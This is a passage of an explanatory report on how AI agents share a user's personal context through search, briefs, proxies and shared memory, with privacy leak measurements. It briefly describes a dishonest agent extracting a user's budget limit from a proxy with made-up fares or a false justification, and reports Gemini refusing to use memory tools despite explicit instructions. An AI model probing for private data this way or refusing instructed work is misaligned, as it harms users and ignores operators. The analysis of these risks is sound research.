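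This works only if the two numbers are on comparable scales. Similarity can't exceed 1, but a raw BM25 score can be much higher, and the penalty for repetition would then have little effect. The paper doesn't mention any rescaling. The sample output on a copy of the General User Models site shows relevance scores of 0.50 and below, so the released version may rescale them.

The formula doesn't include confidence, so a low-confidence entry can rank above a high-confidence one if its words match the query better. An agent receives both the confidence and the relevance score and must not confuse them. In the sample output, a search for "gum" returns an entry that describes the first author as developing an application called "gum", with a confidence of 9 out of 10 and a relevance score of 0.11. An agent that read 0.11 as a probability would doubt the entry, even though it is true.

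### What GUM's search would miss

The released query function is simpler than the one in the paper. It accepts a search phrase, a time window, a maximum number of results (three by default) and an option to match any or all of the words. It has no settings for diversity or decay, and it returns the BM25 results without the language model's check for unrelated entries.

If Maya's travel agent searched for "wedding flights", the search would return only "prefers morning flights", an entry inferred with a confidence of 0.6, because no other entry shares a word with the query. It would miss the $600 budget she had typed in herself. Adding "travel" to the query would bring up the budget, but the agent would still miss the entry about epilepsy, because nothing about a wedding would lead it to search for that word.

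Shaikh and colleagues note that developers can replace BM25 with neural embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning. An embedding search would probably connect flights with a travel budget. It would have more trouble connecting flights with epilepsy, because the two topics are related only indirectly, in that an overnight connection can lead to lost sleep, which can trigger a seizure. Returning more results helps with a profile as short as Maya's but much less with one of 500 entries.

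There is little direct evidence on how well GUM answers an agent's queries. The email study tested retrieval only as part of GUM's own revisions, in which GUM uses a new entry to search for an older one on the same subject. Word matching suits this task because entries like "views ice cream recipes" and "messaged ice cream recipes" share most of their words. An agent's request often shares no words with the entry the agent needs, so good results in revision are weak evidence of how well the search works for agents.

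### Letting the agent search

The agent can also write the query itself, using a search tool that it calls when it judges it needs to know something about the user. If the results don't help, it can search again with different words. GUM offers a version of this through an MCP server that connects chat applications such as the Claude app to the stored entries. General User Models warns that installing the server doesn't start the learning. A separate process has to keep running in the background, or the agent will search an empty or outdated store.

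Every search adds a turn to the agent's loop, and therefore another request to the language model, so it is slower than a lookup made before the agent starts. When a task needs no personal information, the only overhead is the tool's description. The agent can also base its queries on what it finds along the way. For example, after finding that Maya's cheapest fare involves a night in an airport, it could search for "sleep" or "health needs when travelling". A single search based on her original message couldn't take the layover into account.

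But the agent has to suspect there is something to find. A destination and two dates are enough to book a flight, so an agent may never search. If it does search and finds nothing, it can't tell whether Maya has no health needs or it searched for the wrong words. Telling it to search more widely brings back the privacy problem, because an agent that tries every topic will end up with most of the profile.

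A mixture is probably best for someone like Maya. The travel agent should always receive the few entries that could make a trip dangerous or unaffordable if it missed them, and it can search for the rest. Maya is best placed to choose those few because she knows how an overnight connection affects her.

### The Human Context Protocol

GUM's query function works only with GUM. The Human Context Protocol (HCP) is a proposed common interface that would let any AI application query any store of preferences. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is developing it as part of a collaboration with Consumer Reports. An HCP server sits between applications such as ChatGPT and memory managers, the programs that store and retrieve what a system knows about someone. A memory manager can be anything from a saved conversation to a system with several levels of memory. The server doesn't depend on how either side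 works, so in principle Maya could change chatbots without rebuilding her profile.

The server offers a language model three tools. Schema definition helps it understand the user's preferences, preference search lets it use them, and preference update lets it change them. For Maya's trip, the agent might first check the schema and find that her preferences cover travel, money and health. It could then search for the ones relevant to a flight, and afterwards record that she had turned down an early departure.

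The schema could help an agent find entries that nobody thought to ask for. An agent that sees a category called "health needs when travelling" has a reason to search it, even if the request mentioned only a wedding. But category names can themselves reveal private information. An agent that saw one called "seizure precautions" would learn the diagnosis before it had searched for anything.

A common interface also doesn't improve the search behind it. The same request for flight preferences could return the $600 budget from one memory manager but not from another that matches only words. An application developer would struggle to tell the difference, because both would return valid results in the same format.

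### One request through five parts

A fuller design came out of the Global Memory Workshop, organised in March 2026 by the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) divides the system into five parts and presents it as a unified form of HCP. The table traces a request from Maya's travel agent, assuming she has let it read only her travel entries for this trip.

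| Part | What it does | Maya's request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool interface | Lets agents add, search, update and delete entries | The travel agent searches for preferences about flights to a wedding and sends an access token |
| Authorisation service | Checks the token and the categories it covers | The token is valid for travel entries until the trip is over, but not for health or finance |
| Context router | Selects the entries the task needs and removes unrelated details | It selects the budget and the preference for morning flights, and removes the old bookings behind the preference |
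| Memory store | Holds readable entries with their time, source, category and confidence | It supplies both entries, one declared and one inferred with confidence 0.6 |
| Audit log | Keeps a permanent record of every reading and change | It records that the travel agent read two entries, and when |

The tool interface then returns the two entries to the agent. The main difference from a plain search is that other software limits what the agent can get, however it words the request. Stanford HAI treats this as non-negotiable for outside applications, saying that they should never have unrestricted access and that the system should not have to rely on their good behaviour. The design can control information only until the agent receives it. Once the travel agent has the $600 figure, the log can prove that the agent received it but can't stop the agent from passing it on to an airline.

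The design also makes it easier to miss the epilepsy entry. Under the whole-profile method, the travel agent would have received it, but here the authorisation service excludes it before the router checks whether it is relevant. If Maya grants access to her health entries, the agent learns the diagnosis, which is more than it needs. She could avoid both problems by storing "no overnight connections" as a separate travel entry. A router could also produce that instruction if it were allowed to read the diagnosis and pass on only the consequence. But the report describes routers that select and redact, and working out consequences is harder.

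Selecting relevant entries will usually take a language model. Stanford HAI notes that most memory systems in use send this kind of work to models run by outside companies, so the step meant to limit disclosure may itself disclose a good deal. It suggests running small models on the user's device alongside fixed rules, and calling a larger model only with explicit permission. But a small model might be less likely to notice that epilepsy is relevant to a flight.

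The workshop also did not decide what a permission should cover by default, such as a subject area, a purpose, a role or a single session. Permission for "arranging this trip safely" might include the epilepsy entry, which permission for "travel" excludes. A permission based on purpose is closer to what Maya wants, but software can check an entry's category label much more easily than whether the entry serves a purpose.

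### What exists so far

Anyone can install GUM, including its query function and MCP server. The privacy audit is off by default in the released package, so a search may return entries that the version in the paper would have blocked.

HCP is at an earlier stage. The abstracts of *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) and its 2026 conference version, *Position*, both mention a working prototype "to ground discussion", but neither reports a test of it. The lab's project page still lists a reference implementation, the version that other developers would copy, as a goal. The prototype is therefore evidence that someone can build such a server, but not that its searches find the right preferences.

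The five-part design is a proposal, though several of its parts resemble things engineers build routinely, such as access tokens and logs. The context router is the uncertain part, because the design depends on how well it identifies relevant information. The report's examples, such as a pupil who takes her maths profile from one learning platform to another, are illustrations, and the report calls for real pilots in education and health.

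Stanford HAI also lists what a benchmark for such systems should cover, including usefulness for the task, how much the system discloses, whether errors build up, how easily users can repair them, and resistance to attack. If an agent never received an entry it needed, the failure would show up only under usefulness, and perhaps not even there. Agents in MemAudit completed nearly all their tasks even without memory, and a travel agent that booked Maya on an overnight connection within her budget would likewise have completed its task.

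## How work and context are divided among agents

Maya's agents could share her personal context model in at least four ways. Her orchestrator could read the model and write a brief for each specialist, or the specialists could query the model themselves. A developer could also send every request through the same chain of agents, one of which looks up the personal details, or put a proxy in front of the model to answer other agents' questions. The table shows which of her five entries each agent would see.

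| Arrangement | Sees all five entries | Sees some of them | Sees none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator writes briefs | Orchestrator | Travel agent (budget, morning flights); mail agent (writing style) | Calendar agent |
| Specialists query the model | Travel, mail and calendar agents, if nothing limits their searches | | Orchestrator |
| Fixed chain | Operator, Response Generator | Self-Validator (budget, morning flights) | Coordinator |
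| Proxy answers questions | Proxy | Travel agent (morning flights, and a price range instead of the budget); mail agent (writing style) | Calendar agent |

The rows for the orchestrator and the proxy apply if both choose well what to share. The calendar agent needs only the flight times. The travel agent should receive the instruction "no overnight connections" instead of the epilepsy entry.

### What goes into a brief

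*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu et al., 2026) describes every sub-agent by four parts: an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. The instruction and context make up the brief, while the tools and model determine what the sub-agent can do with it. The orchestrator in this system, AOrchestra, can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. It can't search the web or edit a file itself. Each time it delegates, it creates a sub-agent by filling in the four parts. For Maya's flight, the four parts might look like this.

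| Part | What it specifies | Maya's travel agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | The objective and what counts as success | Find a return flight to the wedding and propose the two best options |
| Context | Information selected for this subtask | Spend at most $600. No overnight connections. Maya may prefer mornings, but this is a guess from past trips |
| Tools | The actions available | Flight search, but no payment |
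| Model | The language model that runs the sub-agent | A cheap one, because the search is routine |

When the sub-agent stops, it returns a short summary, any relevant files or references, and any error messages. The orchestrator then decides what to do next.

A brief can include information that a search wouldn't return. The orchestrator can state the consequence of Maya's epilepsy without naming the condition, and explain how much weight to give an uncertain preference. But the sub-agent works only from the instruction and context it receives. If the orchestrator leaves out the rule about overnight connections, the travel agent can't find out about it.

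The same goes for anything Maya said in conversation. Suppose she told the orchestrator that she is giving a reading at the rehearsal, at six on Friday. If the brief only asks for a flight that arrives on Friday, one that lands at seven would satisfy it. Letting the travel agent query the personal context model wouldn't fix this, because nobody would have stored a passing remark about a rehearsal there.

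*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) points out that a plain-language brief is flexible but depends on the orchestrator specifying the task correctly. A language model will usually attempt an incomplete brief, whereas an ordinary software function rejects a call that lacks a required input. A developer could similarly require the most important details, for example with a form that the orchestrator can't submit until it has filled in the spending limit, the latest arrival time and any health constraints, or marked them as unknown.

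### How much context to pass on

Ruan and colleagues tested three amounts of context on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and processing files. Some sub-agents received only an instruction, others also received the orchestrator's full context, and the rest received a selection from that context. The published averages are 86%, 84% and 96%, respectively. However, the published scores for each difficulty level correspond to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, which would make the averages 84%, 84% and 92%.

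The selected context still did best, but only by four questions. Even if those sub-agents had answered the same 42 questions as one of the other groups, plus four more, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight. The context in this test consisted of results from earlier steps in the task, which can run to many pages. Maya's five entries are much shorter, so the result may not apply to them.

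The evidence is stronger that the choice of orchestrator matters. On all 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, AOrchestra scored 80% with Gemini 3 Flash as both orchestrator and sub-agents. When Ruan and colleagues replaced only the orchestrator with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the score fell to 57%. Training the small model on 2,000 examples of orchestration raised the score to 68%. The orchestrator also splits up the task and assigns the tools, so the drop can't be blamed entirely on bad briefs. Still, the result is a concern for anyone who wants a small model on the user's device to read the private entries and brief larger models elsewhere.

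### Specialists with their own manner

SemaClaw, an open-source framework from the appliance maker Midea, gives each specialist a lasting persona and its own system prompt, workflow and tools. The software loads the persona from a text file called SOUL.md at the start of a session. The orchestrator uses these descriptions to decide which specialist should get a task. Each specialist then works in a separate context window and returns only its result.

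SemaClaw keeps each agent's persona separate from what the system remembers about the user. The persona is always present, while the system retrieves stored preferences when they seem relevant. So nobody has to rewrite the personas when Maya changes a preference, and the mail agent can have a different manner from the travel agent.

An agent's persona and the user model mostly apply to different things. A mail agent with a patient, thorough persona might explain to Maya in detail why it flagged a message, but the emails it sends in her name should be short like her own, because the recipients will assume she wrote them. The persona and the user model can conflict over a draft reply, where one calls for thoroughness and the other for brevity, so the developer needs a rule for which takes precedence.

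A persona can also work like a preference that the user never expressed. If a developer describes the travel agent as a bargain hunter, it may choose an inconvenient $300 fare for Maya even though she is happy to spend $600. She would not find the cause in her personal context model, because the instruction is in the agent's own file. Users should therefore be able to read the personas as well as the entries in the model.

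### Specialists that read the user's data themselves

If Maya's specialists query the model directly, they don't depend on the orchestrator to anticipate what they need, and they can pick up a change she makes halfway through the task. But each specialist then has to interpret her preferences itself. The travel agent might treat her preference for morning flights as weak and book an evening one, while the calendar agent treats it as firm and keeps her morning free for travel. If the orchestrator briefs them instead, it interprets her preferences once for all of them.

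The closest tested example is Google's Personal Health Agent, a research system with an orchestrator and three specialist agents (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*). A data-science agent analyses records from wearable devices, a domain-expert agent interprets them alongside medical records and health knowledge, and a coaching agent helps the user set goals. The specialists work directly on the user's records, but these are mostly measurements, such as sleep times and blood tests, rather than short statements about the person.

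The orchestrator first works out what the user wants, then picks one specialist as the main agent and others as support. If someone asks how to sleep better based on last week's data, the coaching agent leads and the data-science agent analyses the week. The main agent checks the combined answer for gaps before the user sees it, partly to avoid asking for information the records already contain. A coach without the data analysis would typically ask how long the user slept. After each turn, the orchestrator saves the user's goals, preferences and obstacles to memory.

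Heydari and colleagues compared this system with a single agent that covered the same skills and a parallel system in which all three specialists answered independently and an orchestrator merged their answers. All three systems ran on Gemini 2.0 Pro and had the same data. The researchers took 50 profiles from a study of Fitbit users and had another language model play each person in a conversation with each system. Twenty ordinary users and five health experts then read the 150 transcripts without knowing which system produced them.

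| | Personal Health Agent | Parallel specialists | Single agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' first choice overall | 48.7% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
| Experts' first choice for quality | 80.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Calls to a language model per turn | 6.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Average response time | 205 seconds | 244 seconds | 36 seconds |

The experts' verdict is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that specialists help by themselves. Users liked the parallel system no better than the single agent, and rated its analysis of personal data lower (55% against 60%, with 70% for the Personal Health Agent). The parallel system's specialists had the same data, so access to data can't explain the Personal Health Agent's gain. It probably did better because one specialist could build on another's findings, or because the main agent checked the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since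 neither baseline had either feature.

Because the users read finished transcripts, they also didn't experience the system's greatest drawback, an average wait of almost three and a half minutes for each reply. Their 1,000 rankings all covered the same 50 sets of conversations, so the results could depend on how those particular conversations went.

Every system had the same data, so the study did not test whether dividing up the work protects privacy. Health specialists also have an obvious reason to read health records. Maya's mail agent does not, so direct queries are riskier for her than they would be for the people in this study.

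### A fixed chain of agents

Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025), in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory*, built a chatbot in which every message follows the same route:

1. The Coordinator decides whether the message needs more context. If it doesn't, the message goes straight to the last agent.
2. The Operator searches recent messages, summaries, long-term memory, the user's profile and the web, then selects what is relevant.
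3. The Self-Validator checks whether the Operator has found enough. If not, it sends the Operator back with instructions.
4. The Response Generator writes the answer, using the profile to match the user's preferences and style.

The chain answers questions but doesn't book anything, so its row in the first table assumes that Maya asks which flight to take. The Response Generator also reads the profile, so giving the search to one agent doesn't keep the profile private. A developer could replace the Response Generator with a travel agent that receives only the Operator's selection. This would be a brief with a second agent checking it. The second agent might notice a missing budget, but it has no better reason than the Operator to ask about sleep or epilepsy.

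Westhäußer and colleagues tested the chain on three sets of questions about past conversations, comparing it with a chatbot that used a standard search. On one set, LoCoMo, the chain raised GPT-4o's correct answers from 58.9% to 78.8%. On another, LongMemEval, it found the right memory more often than the standard search (87.2% against 84.2%) but gave fewer correct answers (72.8% against 77.7%). The chain must have lost or failed to use some of the information even when it found a relevant memory. It stores condensed summaries, which may have left out the details, or the agents may have lost them between the search and the answer.

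A single agent can also make the whole system less accurate. With Gemini 2, removing the Coordinator raised the share of correct answers on LoCoMo from 59.5% to 72.6%. The researchers explain that when the Coordinator was present, Gemini often refused to use the memory tools despite explicit instructions. The Self-Validator's value varied by question set. With GPT-4o, removing it made little difference on two of the sets but lowered the score on LongMemEval by 4.5 percentage points.

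Seven people tried the chatbot on their phones in a five-day pilot, and three dropped out after the first day. The four who stayed liked that it remembered earlier conversations, but three participants found its answers long and generic. The pilot was too small to show whether users would notice the benefit of the extra agents.

### A proxy that answers for the user

*SoDA* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital avatar that stands between the user and other agents. Only the avatar can read the encrypted store of the user's data. It turns the user's request into instructions for outside agents, much like an orchestrator, but it also answers their questions as they work.

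When an agent asks for information, the avatar first checks whether the agent needs it for its stated purpose. It then rates the request's sensitivity from 0 to 10 and multiplies the rating by a strictness setting that the user chooses. The avatar answers automatically if the result is low and negotiates if it is higher. Negotiating can mean giving a less precise answer, asking the agent to justify the request, or asking the user. The avatar refuses the most sensitive requests and logs them. Under a separate fixed rule, it must negotiate or refuse any request whose sensitivity is rated 8 or more.

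Maya's travel agent could find out immediately that she may prefer mornings. It might get only a range for her budget, such as $500 to $750. This would make it harder for an airline to charge her the most she can afford, but the agent might also pick a $700 fare that she can't afford. The proxy could instead approve or reject each fare the agent finds. Even then, an agent could work out her limit by submitting made-up fares. If the limit is a whole number of dollars below 1,000, ten well-chosen fares are enough to find it exactly.

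The travel agent has to think of asking about overnight connections, as it would with a search, unless the proxy rules them out in its first instructions. The main advantage over a one-off brief is that a specialist who notices a gap can ask about it.

Cui and colleagues simulated 360 interactions between the avatar and three agents: a legitimate finance service that needed data about the user's assets (sensitivity 9), a data broker trying to build a profile (8), and an academic service seeking information about the user's public interests (2).

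| Strictness | High-risk requests handled safely | Legitimate services still available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No avatar | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% |

A strictness of 0 protected the user just as well as a strictness of 5, which the researchers call the golden balance. At 0, the multiplication gives zero for every request, so the fixed rule must have provided nearly all the protection. The scoring also rates the finance service as riskier than the data broker, because it measures how sensitive the data is, not who is asking for it. No cut-off on that score could block the broker while admitting the finance service, so the proxy has to rely on its check of the agent's purpose, which a dishonest agent can try to pass with a good excuse.

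Cui and colleagues report that SoDA reduced the user's mental effort by 72% compared with an agent that used ordinary retrieval. They calculated this by adding up estimated times for thinking, typing, clicking and waiting, and no people took part. SoDA completed 93.75% of its tasks and the other agent 81.25%. These percentages equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may be only two runs.

Some of the data still leaves the proxy, because a negotiated answer can contain it in a coarser form. When the user moves to a new service, the receiving agent reads a structured version of the profile to build its own model of the user. Maya would want to know whether a new agent will query the proxy or copy her profile.

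### How well models delegate

In most of these designs, a language model also decides whether to involve another agent at all. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this decision on 166 work tasks, from managing university courses to preparing a research survey. They judged that 89 tasks called for sub-agents and that the main agent could efficiently do the other 77 alone. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without specialised sub-agents available.

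The table shows five of the models. The last two columns convert the published scores into comparisons with the same model working alone. They cover only the tasks on which the model delegated, and the costs cover only the ones among these that it completed.

| Model | Failed to delegate when needed | Delegated when not needed | Success rate compared with working alone | Cost compared with working alone |
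| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 26% lower | 2.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 15% lower | 1.9 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 3% higher | 1.5 times |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 29% higher | about the same |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 25% lower | 1.7 times |

On MS-Eval, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, which hurt its performance. Kimi K3 delegated much less and did better. MiniMax-M3 delegated the least but also did worse than Kimi K3, so delegating less isn't enough to do well. For a personal agent, unnecessary delegation also creates a privacy risk that MS-Eval doesn't measure, because each additional brief could disclose something about the user.

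The researchers also gave one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the ideal delegation plan for each task. It solved about as many tasks as it did alone and took about 13% fewer sequential steps, but cost 3.2 times as much. This suggests that good delegation mainly saves time, though the result depends on how the researchers defined an ideal plan. They wrote the plans to do as much work as possible in parallel and to keep bulky search results away from the main agent.

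Across the eight models, having sub-agents available improved the result or made it more efficient in 625 cases and made things worse in 703. But in 559 of those 1,328 cases, the main agent worked alone, so the differences can't have come from delegation and must come from the different instructions or from chance. In more than half of the cases where a model succeeded alone but failed with sub-agents available, a sub-agent's failure carried over into the final result. An orchestrator that delegates Maya's flight search should therefore check the fare and the connection before it tells the mail agent when she will arrive.

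### Choosing between the arrangements

No study here compares all four arrangements on the same personal tasks. The table lists the most likely weaknesses of each arrangement, inferred mainly from how the arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Information that may go missing | Exposure | Extra cost | Tracing a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator writes briefs | Anything the orchestrator leaves out | One agent reads everything | Writing briefs and checking results | A saved brief records what the specialist knew |
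| Specialists query the model | The conversation, and entries nobody searches for | Potentially every specialist | Searches by each specialist | A log can record what an agent read, but not how it interpreted it |
| Fixed chain | Details dropped between steps | At least the agent that searches | Several model calls for each personal question | The fixed order makes it easier to find the faulty step |
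| Proxy answers questions | Exact values, and answers nobody asks for | The proxy, plus whatever it discloses | A check on every question | A log can record each question and answer |

The best measurements are of time and cost. Using several agents slowed the Personal Health Agent's replies and raised bills in MS-Eval. With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra cost $0.79 per GAIA question, while a single agent with the same model cost $0.07. AOrchestra answered 80% of the questions correctly and the single agent 49%, so the extra money may be worth it for a hard task but probably isn't for a simple flight search. These figures compare several agents with one, so they don't show whether briefs cost more than direct queries.

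The measurements of lost information are indirect. AOrchestra's small test concerned the results of earlier steps, and the drop on LongMemEval could come from the summaries as much as from the chain. There is even less evidence on exposure, because only the SoDA simulation measured what other agents could obtain. With briefs, fewer agents would see the diagnosis by design, as long as the specialists can't also query the user model. A developer would have to enforce that limit, including for any agents the specialists call.

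Heydari and colleagues argue that separate specialists make a system easier to understand, because a developer can trace an output back to the agent responsible. Zhu and colleagues are less optimistic about orchestrators that plan as they go. When a task fails, the fault may lie in the plan, in a specialist's work or in the handover between them, and the developer has to reconstruct the orchestrator's reasoning to find out. To address this, SemaClaw has a language model write down the subtasks and their dependencies first, then ordinary software runs them in order. If Maya ended up on an overnight flight, she could then check whether the brief for the flight search had ruled out overnight flights. None of these studies measured traceability by asking people to find which agent had made a mistake.

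For a trip like hers, briefs seem the best starting point, as long as the orchestrator is a capable model and the travel agent can ask it questions. The travel agent could then ask whether a night in an airport would be acceptable, and the orchestrator, which has read the epilepsy entry, could answer no.

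## What agents write back and how errors spread

An agent may finish a task with information about the user that the personal context model doesn't contain. Suppose Maya tells her mail agent to keep its replies short, and a week later asks her travel agent to explain fares in more detail. The mail agent proposes the write-back "prefers short replies", and the travel agent proposes "prefers detailed replies".

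A person or program has to decide whether each proposed entry is true, which agents it applies to and which agents may read it. For example, the mail agent might record that Maya prefers short replies, and another agent might later record that she prefers long ones. Both entries are true, but each applies only to the agent that wrote it. If the store keeps both as general facts about Maya, every agent receives contradictory information. If the newer entry replaces the older one, the mail agent starts sending her long messages. A system that revises related entries together, as GUM does, might merge the two into "prefers replies of medium length", which Maya never said.

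She may want the same length from both agents and be correcting them in opposite directions because the mail agent is wordy and the travel agent is curt. Either entry would then mislead an agent other than the one she was talking to.

### Four scopes for an entry

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes MIXUA, a memory system from Amazon that several users and agents share. It files each entry under one of four scopes. The examples here are invented.

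| Scope | Who can read the entry | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair | One user with one agent | Maya wants detailed replies from her travel agent |
| User | One user with all of their agents | Maya wants dates written with the day first |
| Agent | All users of one agent | The travel agent tends to misread return dates |
| Global | Everyone | An airline's booking form rejects accented letters |

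MIXUA distinguishes the users and agents for whom an entry is valid, *G*, from those it can reach without exposing the user it came from, *D*. An entry's audience must lie within both (Aud ⊆ *G* ∩ *D*). For example, a hotel discount code for wedding guests might work for anyone, but it reveals which wedding Maya is attending, so it should stay with her.

After an agent attempts a task, a language model splits the record of the attempt into two streams. The reusable stream contains lessons that could help a stranger, with names and file paths generalised. The protected stream contains facts about the user and how they like things done. Each stream has its own writer, which turns it into entries, and the writer that sees protected material can create only pair and user entries. Software, not the writer, labels each entry by its stream. This prevents a writer from publishing something private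 by mistake, but if the model that splits the record puts a private detail in the reusable stream, that detail can still reach everyone.

Each entry records a situation, a lesson, a scope and where the entry came from. If a user wants different things from different agents, the writer adds a pair entry and leaves the existing entry alone. The writer may delete an entry only when a new attempt disproves it, and must give a reason. Under these rules, Maya's request to the travel agent wouldn't erase what she told the mail agent.

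MIXUA can also periodically use a language model to review every entry in the store. The model widens or narrows scopes one step at a time and merges entries that describe the same situation and recommend the same behaviour. If Maya asks two agents separately for day-first dates, the review can replace the two pair entries with one user entry. The review can never move a protected entry beyond its owner.

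These scopes protect Maya's information from other users more than from her own agents. If MIXUA recorded her epilepsy under the user scope, her mail agent could read it. She also couldn't limit an entry to her travel and calendar agents, because each scope covers either one agent or all of them. Wang and colleagues list the lack of scopes for groups of agents as a limitation.

MIXUA also checks lessons with the automatic graders that come with its test tasks, and the writer must trust the grader over the agent's own claim of success. Maya's agents would lack this check, because no grader can determine for a travel agent whether she minded getting up for a 7 a.m. flight.

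### The test with five users and seven agents

Wang and colleagues tested MIXUA on a benchmark they built, CrossLearnBench, with five synthetic users and seven agents. Each agent combined a language model with the software that runs it, such as Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The tasks, mostly programming and spreadsheet problems, came from seven existing datasets. The agents made 171 attempts in each of three rounds.

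After each task, the agent also had to write a short summary document. Each user had a preferred filename, date format and section order, and banned one kind of markup, such as bullet points. The users stated these preferences only in the first round. The retention score is the share of document checks that the agents passed once nobody was reminding them.

| Memory | Pass rate in round 3 | Preferences retained in later rounds | Preferences retained on new tasks | Cost per attempt |
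| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.0% | 11% | not reported | $0.30 |
| Separate store for each user and agent | 77.6% | 80% | 79% | $0.60 |
| One store per user, shared by their agents | 80.4% | 37% | 20% | $1.24 |
| One store per agent, shared by its users | 78.6% | 12% | 10% | $0.66 |
| One store for everyone | 85.5% | 11% | 10% | $1.77 |
| MIXUA with review | 89.8% | 89% | 90% | $3.43 |

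The two stores shared between users received no protected material, so they had little chance of retaining preferences. When the researchers added it, retention in later rounds rose to 33% for the store kept for each agent and 15% for the store kept for everyone. But users' preferences then appeared in other people's memory in 26.3% and 5.5% of checks, respectively.

MIXUA's pass rate is impressive, but much of the gain came from other people's experience. The version of MIXUA without review gained 15.3 points over no memory, but only 9.0 when the global scope was removed. About nine in ten attempts in the later rounds also repeated a task from the first round, so a stored lesson could contain the fix for the same bug. In another test, with randomly assigned tasks, MIXUA still gained 10.1 points on tasks that nobody had tried.

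The more relevant comparison for one person's agents is between separate stores, which scored 77.6%, and a shared store, which scored 80.4%. With the shared store, the agents were slightly better at getting the work done but much worse at remembering how the user wanted it done.

The cost figures cover the agent and the memory writer but not the splitter, which cost nearly half as much as the writers across the main experiments. A cheaper version of MIXUA, in which a coding agent wrote and reviewed the entries, cost $1.22 per attempt. It passed 87.1% of tasks in round 3 and retained 86% of preferences.

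### Why the shared store lost preferences

Conflicting preferences can't explain most of the loss. Each user wanted the same filename, sections and markup from every agent, and only the date format varied. Each of these four preferences had one check, so an agent that got every date wrong and everything else right would have scored 75%, about twice the shared store's result.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the 37%, but their other results suggest that lessons about tasks crowded out the preferences. MIXUA and the single stores could add up to 40,000 characters from each scope to a prompt, choosing the entries whose situations most resembled the task. The shared store supplied 39,600 characters on average, so it was nearly always full. The separate stores supplied only 23,000, which left room for the preferences. A lesson about spreadsheet formulas resembles a spreadsheet task more closely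 than a preference about filenames does, so the preference is likely to be left out first when space runs out.

The separate stores had a similar problem when they accumulated more entries. In the random-task test, with a limit of 20,000 characters, their retention fell from 87% to 44% by the eighth round. Here Wang and colleagues do suggest a cause, which is that the preferences were "plausibly" competing with 1,700 task entries for space.

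Agents can share preferences well if the preferences have their own storage space. In MIXUA, most task lessons went into the global scope, which had its own limit. When agents could see only the user scope, they retained up to 91% of preferences on new tasks. This makes crowding the most likely explanation, though the researchers would need to test the original shared store with more space to confirm it.

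Maya's developer could avoid this problem by reserving part of the prompt for preferences, or by always including the few preferences that apply to everything an agent writes. Otherwise, her agents' prompts might include more and more about airline websites and leave out how she likes her emails.

### Smaller limits and searchable files

MIXUA has up to four times as much space as a single store, so its advantage could come from longer prompts. Wang and colleagues tested this by lowering the limit for each scope.

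| Limit per scope (characters) | Gain in pass rate over no memory | Preferences retained on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8.4 points | 60% |
| 5,000 | 10.4 points | 66% |
| 10,000 | 13.1 points | 78% |
| 20,000 | 14.0 points | 87% |
| 40,000 | 16.3 points | 91% |

At a limit of 10,000, MIXUA supplied 22,800 characters per task and gained 13.1 points, while the single store for everyone supplied 39,700 and gained 11.5. So the scopes seem to help with choosing useful entries as well as making room for more. Preferences still suffered under tight limits. The results in the last column fit the crowding explanation, since those runs used the same store and changed only how much of it the agents received.

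In a file-based version, agents received one file per scope and had to search the files themselves. This produced a gain of 14.5 points, nearly as much as automatic retrieval, but agents needed 17.0 turns per task instead of 13.9 and retained 75% of preferences on new tasks instead of 90%. An agent fixing a bug has an obvious reason to search for earlier fixes but less reason to check for style preferences, such as a dislike of bullet points.

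### What leaked between users and agents

To test privacy, the researchers put invented personal details in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-finished loan application, beside the task. Each user had nine details that were always private, including a social security number, and fourteen whose privacy depended on a real person's answers to a 2014 Pew survey. The researchers then looked for these details where they didn't belong, such as in memory that other users could read.

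Three of the four MIXUA versions had no violations in about 18,000 checks each. The fourth, in which a coding agent wrote the entries without review, had four, or about 0.02%. However, the checks included details in files that the agent never opened. Agents using that version opened a file containing those details in only 11% of attempts, so the rate for details they saw could be closer to 0.2%. The researchers also searched mainly for exact wording and had a language model look for paraphrases in only a fifth of the checks.

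Memory seemed to make agents more likely to open private files. They opened one in 8% of attempts without memory and 24% with the reviewed version of MIXUA in the table. Wang and colleagues don't explain the increase, but it may occur because protected entries mention the files. For example, one agent opened a passport worksheet and left a note about it with the personal details removed.

Preferences leaked more often, turning up in another user's memory in 3.6% of checks for that version. Without review, the rate was 4.8%.

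A smaller test measured leaks between one user's own agents. The user asked one agent not to share three details of a work project. Without the pair scope, at least one of these details appeared in memory for the user's personal tasks with other agents 95% of the time. With the pair scope, this fell to 22%, which is still high given the user's explicit request.

Removing the pair scope didn't harm preference retention in the main test, which was 93% without it and 90% with it. An entry in the user scope can include the condition "when this user works with the travel agent". That would be enough to handle Maya's conflicting requests about length, but it wouldn't keep information secret, because every agent would still read the entry.

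### The phishing email

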